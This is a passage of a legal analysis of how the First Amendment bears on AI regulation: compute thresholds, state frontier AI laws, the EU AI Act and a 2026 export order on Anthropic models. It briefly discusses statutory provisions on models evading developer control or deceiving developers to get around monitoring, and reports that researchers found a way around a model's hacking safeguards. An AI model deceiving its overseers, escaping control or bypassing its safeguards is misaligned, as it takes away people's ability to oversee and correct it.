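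The drafters chose the lower threshold because even small specialized models can be dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents.

But the lower threshold also makes the rule depend on subject matter. Suppose two developers each use 10^24 operations, one to train a model on protein sequences and the other to train one on weather records. Only the first has to report, and an official can't identify it without knowing what the data is about. A challenger would argue that this makes the rule content-based on its face under *Reed*.

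The government could reply that a protein sequence is not a message, and that a model that designs molecules is more like a file for a 3D printer than an adviser. The order's wording supports this, because a language model trained mainly on biology papers, which are text rather than sequences, would not have met the lower threshold. But the Tenth Circuit treated water samples and habitat notes as protected in the Wyoming case. A court that took the same view of genetic data would probably find the 10^23 rule content-based, though the general threshold could stand without it.

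The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on either number. According to the Center for Data Innovation, three states now have laws that cover the most capable models. California's law uses the same 10^26 figure.

### When a neutral law has a forbidden purpose

The general threshold does not refer to any topic, so a challenger would have to show that its purpose makes it content-based. The precedents on whether a law's purpose can do this seem to conflict at first.

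David O'Brien, who burned his draft card, argued that Congress had banned the practice to silence protesters. The Supreme Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid statute for an "alleged illicit legislative motive". O'Brien relied on statements by three members of Congress, but the Court pointed out that other legislators might not share one member's reasons, and that Congress could pass the identical law again after a "wiser" speech. The justices gave more weight to the committee reports, in which the committees objected to "defiant" card burning by dissenters but also feared that it would disrupt the draft.

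In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration", meaning its justification for the rule. New York City's justification was controlling noise in Central Park, which has nothing to do with what the music expresses. The concert organizers objected that the city also wanted good sound, which they considered an artistic judgment. The Court responded by citing the trial judge's finding that, in practice, the city's technician left the balance of instruments and voices to the performers.

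A law can fail this test without naming any message, as the Supreme Court's *United States v. Eichman* (1990) shows. After the Court protected flag burning in 1989, Congress passed a statute against anyone who knowingly "mutilates, defaces, physically defiles, burns" or tramples on an American flag. Protesters soon burned flags on the Capitol steps and in Seattle. The government argued that the law protected the flag's physical integrity, regardless of what the person meant by damaging it.

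Justice Brennan, writing for five justices, reasoned that a person who secretly destroyed a flag in a basement would not harm the flag's standing as a national symbol. The government's interest arose only when someone communicated a message by how they treated a flag. The Court found support for this in the statute's verbs and in its exemption for disposing of a worn or soiled flag, which people traditionally do out of respect. It applied strict scrutiny and held that the government could not prosecute the protesters under the statute.

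Brennan took the government's own explanation and asked whether it would still make sense if nobody received a message, so he did not have to find that Congress had hidden its motive. This fits *O'Brien*, where the Court distinguished laws that exist because the communication "is itself thought to be harmful". A developer could therefore challenge a compute trigger without proving that any legislator had lied.

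### A large model in a basement

In an AI version of Brennan's example, a developer trains a model above the threshold and runs it where no person ever reads its output. If the government fears only that the model will explain how to grow a virus, that danger is gone, but the model could still break into a hospital's network, because the attack doesn't depend on anyone understanding the output.

Biden's order mentioned both kinds of danger. It defined the models of concern as those that could pose a serious risk, for example by making it substantially easier for non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by escaping human control through deception. The weapons example depends largely on a person reading an answer, at least for a language model, but the cyberattack example does not. A model has to communicate with people to deceive them, but the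 harm comes from what it does after its overseers have lost control.

The government would argue that it was regulating physical harm. Its threshold applied whether a model was trained on poetry or pathogens, and the government would have had the same reason to worry about cyberattacks even if no model could answer a biology question.

A developer would reply that the order's first concern was weapons, and that also covering harmless models does not fix the constitutional problem with a law's purpose. The flag statute also applied to people who had no message, and the Court still held it unconstitutional as applied to the protesters. On this view, the government delays or burdens every large model because it fears the information someone might get from a few of them.

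Recent case law favors the government when a law has mixed purposes. In the TikTok case, Congress had worried that China might manipulate the content Americans saw on the app, as well as collect their data. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the act, after concluding that Congress would have passed it because of the data collection alone. A government could similarly argue that it would have adopted a compute trigger because of cyberattacks alone. This reasoning makes it rather easy to defend a doubtful law by adding a respectable purpose, so a court should ask for real evidence that the added purpose would have been enough. There is plenty of such evidence for the general threshold but none for the biological one, because fear of cyberattacks cannot explain a special rule for models of DNA.

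### Evidence of a threshold's purpose

A court would begin with the law's text and findings. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), reproduced in Open Casebook's *The Distinction Between Content-Based vs. Content-Neutral Laws*, cable companies challenged a rule that made them carry local television stations. Justice Kennedy wrote that a law with neutral text is content-based if its "manifest purpose" is to regulate speech because of its message. He found no such purpose in this rule, although the companies pointed out that Congress had praised local news and educational programs. The findings showed that Congress mainly wanted to preserve free television for the 40 percent of Americans without cable, and the rule helped full-power stations whatever they broadcast.

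A challenger to Biden's order would have quoted its opening section, which lists disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use. Under *Turner*, one word in a general introduction would probably not have mattered much, since the reporting duty rested on national defense and protecting critical infrastructure. In *Sorrell*, by contrast, Vermont lost partly because its formal findings objected to what drug marketers were telling doctors.

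Hearings and speeches are weaker evidence, for the reasons given in *O'Brien*. A senator calling large models "libraries for terrorists" would be awkward for the state's lawyers but would not decide the case. A committee report that discussed only weapons instructions would damage the state's defense much more.

Exemptions can reveal a purpose that the main rule does not, as the exemption for worn flags did. An exemption for universities or small companies would look innocent, but one for models that only produce news summaries would suggest that legislators were sorting models by subject. TikTok made a similar argument about the act's exclusion for companies running apps mainly for product, business or travel reviews. The Court did not reach that argument because the exclusion did not apply to the part of the act that named TikTok.

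The power to change a compute threshold may be the most revealing evidence of whether it stands in for a capability. Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so the numbers were only a temporary stand-in for the dangerous capabilities in the definition. The order made this explicit for foreign customers training models on American cloud services. The Secretary was to decide which technical conditions gave a model "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and until then 10^26 operations on a sufficiently powerful computing cluster would count. A challenger could fairly call that a capability trigger written as a number. That argument would help the challenger little here, because the capability concerned cyberattacks. It would help far more if a statute told an agency to lower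 the threshold whenever smaller models became able to explain how to make a pathogen.

### The case for counting compute

The policy case for these thresholds is independent of the First Amendment. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler 2024) argues that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Training at this scale costs many millions of dollars, so academic researchers and most small companies fall below the threshold.

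Supporters generally want compute thresholds to serve as a filter that triggers closer examination. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) advised a California working group to combine compute thresholds with capability tests, which track risk more closely, and warned that any fixed number will become obsolete. The computer scientist Sara Hooker is more critical, calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

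### Why the number goes out of date

#### Better training methods

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. At the slow rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. At the fast rate, it would take less than 3 × 10^22, which is below even the order's figure for biological models. This range is too wide for a legislature to sensibly write a schedule of future thresholds into a statute.

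Regulators can lower the threshold, but a lower threshold covers more models that pose no danger. Two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time of the Institute for Law & AI article. *The Closing Window* warns that if training methods improve without limit, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and regulating by compute would probably stop being feasible.

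#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can keep much of the large one's ability with far less training computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling a deployed model's abilities from the original training run. A law could count the large model's training computation toward the small one's total, but a developer who distilled somebody else's model might not know how much that training used.

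#### Computation at the time of use

A model can also perform better if it uses more computation on each request, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by trying many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that makes heavy use of these methods. The compute thresholds it surveyed all counted only the computation used in training.

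*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a rough correction, which is to add the logarithms of the two amounts of compute, each with its own weight:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute at the time of use)

If training and run-time computation have equal weights (a = b), a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 100 times as much computation when it runs gets the same score as one trained with 10^26. The right weights are uncertain, and users can increase run-time computation themselves by asking the same question many times.

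Such a rule would still not mention any topic, but it would burden the process of answering a user, which is closer to speech than training is. A developer could compare it to a limit on how long an author may think before writing. The state would prefer to compare it to New York's limit on concert volume, and that comparison would be more likely to succeed if the rule required a review rather than capping the computation.

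#### Small biological models

A general threshold misses specialized models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took very little computation to train compared with leading language models. In some fields, training may take so little computation that no threshold is practical. Setting a separate threshold for such a field also creates a constitutional problem, as it does with the 10^23 figure.

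### A rough threshold in court

A compute trigger would probably survive intermediate scrutiny despite these weaknesses. A state would not have to prove that 10^26 is the best possible number, just as New York did not have to prove in *Ward* that supplying its own sound technician was the least intrusive way to limit concert noise.

The state would still have to show that the threshold does some good. That is easy while the most dangerous models are also among the largest, but it becomes harder each year the threshold stays the same. A developer might lose a challenge when a law takes effect and win one several years later, after small models have gained the same abilities and the law still requires a review only for large ones.

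Regular updates would solve that problem, but they need a standard, and the natural standard is capability. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause that confines updates to the most advanced models in some field, or to those that materially increase the risk of a specified harm. If the specified harm is death or damage from cyberattacks, the clause supports the argument that the state is regulating physical danger. If it is public access to weapons information, the agency would be adjusting the threshold based on what models can explain, and a court could treat the law as a knowledge trigger.

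### Thresholds based on the developer

A legislature could instead apply its rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI development. These rules could cover everything a company does, including distillation and heavy computation when models are used, and would not depend on how efficiently the company trained any one model. California's law already adds a revenue test for its strictest duties.

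Such a rule distinguishes between speakers, which *Turner* allows if the distinction is not "a subtle means of exercising a content preference". A distinction based on size can be such a means. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax on the advertising income of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The Court later said in *O'Brien* that it had done so because of the tax's inevitable effect on the press, not the legislature's motive. AI companies could cite *Grosjean* if a spending threshold covered only a few of them, particularly if those few had criticized the state's officials. The state could answer that large developers build the most capable models, whereas a newspaper does not become more dangerous as its circulation grows.

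Arnold and Bernardo still prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, because the risks that concern them come from the models, and the companies that make models vary considerably. A small company with a dangerous biological model could escape both kinds of threshold, and a legislature that wanted to cover that company would probably have to mention biology in the statute.

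## The state frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to developers according to compute and revenue, so they leave out a small company with a dangerous biological model. They mention biological weapons only in defining the risks that covered developers must assess. Those developers must then publish what they are doing about the risks. A challenge to these laws would therefore probably start with the developers' reports, which are plainly speech, rather than with the models' answers.

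### One text in three states

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to change it. She had objected that it would burden large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance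 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which brought the act into line with California's law.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, all enacted, define the covered developers and the risks in almost the same words.

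| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Risk to assess | Mass casualties or damage from weapons help, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control | Same | Same |
| Duty to publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a yearly independent audit |
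| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |

### Coverage by compute and revenue

A model's capabilities do not affect whether the laws cover its developer. An official can identify covered developers from computing records and company accounts, without reading any model's output.

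The laws also cover only foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and designs for a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences falls outside that definition, however dangerous it is. The states avoided the problem that President Biden's order created by setting a lower threshold for biological models. California's legislators acknowledged the gap this leaves, finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state may address a problem in stages like this.

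A challenger could still attack the purpose of the compute threshold, but the three laws contain little text to quote in support. California's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and two of those three dangers do not depend on anyone reading a model's answer. New York's version of the finding omits the examples, and the Illinois act has no findings.

California's rules for updating the definitions are similarly cautious. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions so that they continue to cover models at the frontier. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify this. None of the factors it must consider refers to what a model can explain. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

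### The definition of catastrophic risk

Dangerous capabilities enter the laws through the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
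- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The item on weapons is worded almost the same as the sample knowledge trigger. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, which strengthens the state's argument that it has identified a danger rather than a topic. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* remains an obstacle to that argument.

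SB 53's item on cyberattacks and crimes describes actions. It doesn't cover attacks in which a hacker directs each step while the model supplies advice and code, because a person is supervising the model. SB 1047 would have covered precise instructions for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 dropped that coverage, which was the part of the hacking rule that was hardest to defend. The narrower wording is safer in court, but it leaves out a common danger because many attackers will supervise their tools.

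Extortion and some kinds of theft are committed largely through words. For example, a model could pose as a supplier and email a company's accountant to obtain a payment. Officials would have to read the email to establish what happened, but the First Amendment already does not protect fraud, and theft is a crime under other laws, so the state would not need a new First Amendment exception.

Loss of control also mainly concerns action, although it can involve deception. The laws require a developer to report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt. An investigator would read the model's messages to find out whether it was evading oversight, much as Austin's officials read billboards to check whether they advertised something at the same location.

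### Information that is publicly available elsewhere

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a textbook or another source that is not a foundation model.

Like the similar exclusion in SB 1047, this one limits the law to the additional danger that models create. But it also gives a challenger evidence that the definition covers risks from "information", since legislators would otherwise have had no reason to exempt some of those risks. On balance the exclusion should still help the state, because the phrase about expert-level weapons assistance would probably make the definition content-based anyway.

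The wording leaves two practical questions open. The first is what "substantially similar form" means when a model combines facts from 50 papers into a single procedure and then explains why a user's experiment failed. No library offers that help, even if every fact is public. A state would argue that the form is different, because an exclusion that covered such answers would exempt much of what worries regulators.

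The other question concerns information that is public only because another AI model provides it. A developer cannot count such information as public, even if anybody can download the other model's weights for free. The developer could fairly argue that assessing its own model's answers achieves little when people can get the same information from the other model. The state could reply that without this limit, each company would excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's.

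### Thresholds that developers write themselves

All three laws require a large developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies, and to comply with that framework. None of them names a capability that would require a developer to withhold a model. In New York, a large developer that doesn't comply with its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximums in Illinois are the same, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

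These laws can therefore still involve a capability trigger, but the developer writes it. If a company committed in its framework to withhold any model that doubles novices' success at growing a virus, and then released such a model, the state could sue. The company might object that the state was punishing it for distributing information, and the state would answer that the company chose the rule and was free to change it. All three laws let a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company's objection would be stronger if officials pressed developers to adopt particular thresholds.

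These laws also do not give officials power to approve or reject a model, which makes them hard to challenge as prior restraints. The New York and Illinois laws come closest, because they bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not cover the model's capabilities. Unlike the encryption rules in *Bernstein*, the filing provisions contain no vague national-security ground for refusal. But the regulators may ask for further information in the statement, and a demand for test results would make the filing more like a license application.

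### Compelled disclosure and the Zauderer test

SB 53 requires developers to publish statements on their own websites, and those statements are speech under any theory. A developer challenging this duty would therefore not have to prove that model outputs or weights are speech. This makes compelled disclosure the first real First Amendment risk for these laws. By requiring a report on dangerous capabilities, legislators avoided regulating the model's answers directly, but they dictated a subject on which the developer must speak. The state's best chance of avoiding strict scrutiny is to persuade a court to classify the report as commercial speech.

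The mildest test for commercial speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the test requires that a mandated disclosure be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

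Courts disagree about what "uncontroversial" means. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is controversial. A year later the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about radiation from cell phones, saying it did not make retailers take sides in a heated political controversy. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about how much AI models help people make biological weapons, so a required statement on that question could fail for the same reason.

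#### X Corp. v. Bonta

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a serious problem for California. X Corp., formerly Twitter, challenged a state law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation. The trial judge had allowed the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

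California had specified the categories companies had to address, including hate speech, misinformation and radicalization. The court called these topics "intensely debated and politically fraught". It suggested that a state could require companies to publish their terms of service and the moderation policies they already had.

The same court's 2024 ruling on the risk reports in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code is an even closer parallel to SB 53. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to "opine on and mitigate" children's exposure to harmful content.

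#### The parts of an SB 53 report

SB 53 requires several kinds of statement, and these decisions affect them differently. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. These disclosures fit easily within *Zauderer*.

The safety framework looks like the existing policies that the *X Corp.* panel was willing to let a state demand. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to write a framework if they have none and to cover ten listed topics. California can reply that the burden is light, because its legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily.

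The summaries of risk assessments are the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. A large developer must report the results of its assessment of "catastrophic risk", a category the state defined, and those results may suggest that its product could help kill people. Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be more wary of disclosures that undercut a company's own message than of those that explain how a product works. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments.

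California can reasonably answer that breaking into a hospital's network is an action, not an opinion, and that the developer chooses its own methods and thresholds. A report that a model completed a simulated attack without help states a test result, but a report on expert-level weapons assistance takes more judgment, since someone has to decide how much the model's answers would help. The difference between knowledge and action therefore also affects how much judgment goes into a report, although it no longer determines which developers must write one.

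If a court applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to publish summaries, a challenger would point to a less restrictive alternative in SB 53 itself. The law already has large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the challenger would ask why the state could not receive all risk assessments that way. The state could answer that publication lets outside researchers find mistakes, and that the law lets developers remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public.

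The Ninth Circuit may treat disclosure duties separately, as it did with two California climate laws. In November 2025 it paused enforcement of a law on reporting climate-related financial risk pending appeal but let a companion law on corporate climate data proceed, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). A similar split in a challenge to SB 53 would leave the duty to disclose basic facts in place and block the duty to disclose risk summaries.

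### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first court test of an AI disclosure law in California concerns AB 2013, which has no capability or compute trigger. It requires developers of any size to post a summary of the training data for their publicly available generative AI systems. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material and when the developer collected it. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

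On March 4, 2026, Judge Bernal refused to block the law. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts his reasoning. He first found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A buyer might want to know, for instance, whether a developer had used certain medical data. Bernal was tempted to apply the *Zauderer* test because the summaries seemed factual, but he chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

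xAI also argued that California wanted to influence Grok's answers by exposing data it considered biased. Bernal found that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and not from the statute or any legislator. He thought it strained credulity to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, though he left xAI free to prove later that they were of little use.

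On appeal, xAI asked for strict scrutiny and argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California's attorney general called the summaries "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the Ninth Circuit argument on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

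A win for California would help defend SB 53, but perhaps only in part. Bernal relied on the summaries' usefulness to customers, but most of the people killed by a released pathogen would not be the developer's customers. SB 53's findings are about protecting the public and informing the government. California could correctly argue that a hospital choosing a model also cares whether the model might escape control, but that is not the main reason for the law.

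xAI's argument about influencing answers would also be stronger against SB 53. AB 2013 asks only for a description of data. A framework under SB 53 must explain how the developer applies safeguards against catastrophic risk, and for weapons knowledge the usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse. The state leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer, but it plainly hopes that models will give fewer answers of this kind.

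### Extra duties in New York and Illinois

Judge Forrest's question would be even harder for New York to answer. New York requires a developer's framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail", which California's text does not, and the new office that enforces the act may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. A court could uphold the statute and still strike down a later rule that required developers to give their opinions.

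Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the audits in Illinois go further than anything in California or New York. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company to check whether it has followed the law's framework and disclosure rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings on its website, so it may have to publish another party's criticism of its conduct. The audits may still be easier to defend than the risk summaries, because a finding about whether a company followed the rules is closer to a fact than a prediction about catastrophe is.

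All three laws also restrict what developers say voluntarily. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The ban covers more than advertising, so it could reach a chief executive's essay or testimony. States can punish misleading advertisements but not every lie. The Ninth Circuit, for example, struck down Idaho's ban on lying to enter a farm. The AI laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which should protect most honest predictions.

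### The European Union and Congress

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers models based on their capabilities. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers of designated or presumed models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The First Amendment does not apply to the act. EU law protects freedom of expression, but European courts generally ask whether a restriction is proportionate and do not follow *Reed*'s rule about laws that name a subject. The definition of high-impact capabilities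 might be content-neutral even under American law, because it compares models by general ability and names no dangerous topic.

Congress could replace the states' triggers with its own. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. President Trump had already issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as part of a wider debate over federal and state authority. But a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. One bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data. It would raise much the same questions as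 xAI's case but would not replace the states' rules on catastrophic risk.

California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits. If Congress displaced the state laws, developers would have no reason to challenge them. A federal knowledge trigger would face the same First Amendment objections, though the government could ask for the deference it received in *Holder*.

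## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the federal government restricted two of Anthropic's AI models because of their hacking ability, without a new law from Congress. The Commerce Department's order named the models without specifying a capability, and the department published neither its evidence nor its standard. The order required a license before any foreigner could use either model, whereas the state AI laws do not require developers to get permission for each model. If a model's outputs are speech, the government was licensing speech, which courts allow only under strict conditions.

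### The shutdown and the reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

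On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

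Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the workaround enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It added that almost no new model could be released if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

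Anthropic later tested that claim, and several less capable models found the same flaws. The Amazon report also included one piece of code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Commerce did not publish a technical assessment to compare them with.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of American organizations to use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to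 future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

### An "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can send to tell a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce does not publish the letters, though public rules often follow.

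Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation against exports that could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The intelligence regulation fits badly with an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, lost access while it was testing the models.

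The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best case for acting this way. If officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not explain why the government kept its standard private after the models were offline.

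Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about that standard on June 18 (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged every model by the same test, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

### Weights, outputs or access

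It was unclear what Commerce was controlling. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests it could have been the model weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, or any access to the running model. Rozenshtein, one of the scholars who defended SB 1047 against the free-speech objection, draws this distinction for export law, but the First Amendment question also depends on which of the three was controlled.

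#### The weights

Export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and users receive only the model's answers. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

This would also be the easiest control to defend under the First Amendment, because the government could justify it by what the file does when a computer runs it. A developer could argue, as Paradis does, that weights are compiled speech. But a court that followed *Corley*, the DVD-copying case, would probably apply intermediate scrutiny.

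#### The outputs

The Export Control Reform Act defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. Some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item. Rozenshtein reasons that an answer explaining how to develop or use such software could arguably count as technology, and giving that answer to a foreigner would then be an export.

On this view the government would be controlling information, which would give a developer a very strong basis for citing *Sorrell*. The rule would apply to an answer because of the information it contains, so it would work like a knowledge trigger. The government would reply that the test is whether the information is useful for operating a controlled item, not its subject. That reply is hard to defend after *Holder*, in which the Court treated a ban on specialized advice as content-based.

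The software flaws described in the Amazon report show why a concern about hacking does not always produce an action trigger. Model output that shows a programmer where a program is weak is information that defenders need to repair the program. The demonstration code, like other exploit code, is harder to classify.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Commerce was controlling the models' outputs. Lutnick's letter named the two models but no category of output, and it did not identify the controlled items that the outputs would help someone make or use. Commerce has also said that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, and most of the outputs did not exist yet.

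#### Any access

The letter's wording best fits a ban on access. Such a ban applies to every subject, so a user in Toronto loses help with recipes as well as with hacking. A court might therefore call it content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, but its breadth would make it hard to justify even under that test.

Export law is a further difficulty because Commerce had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

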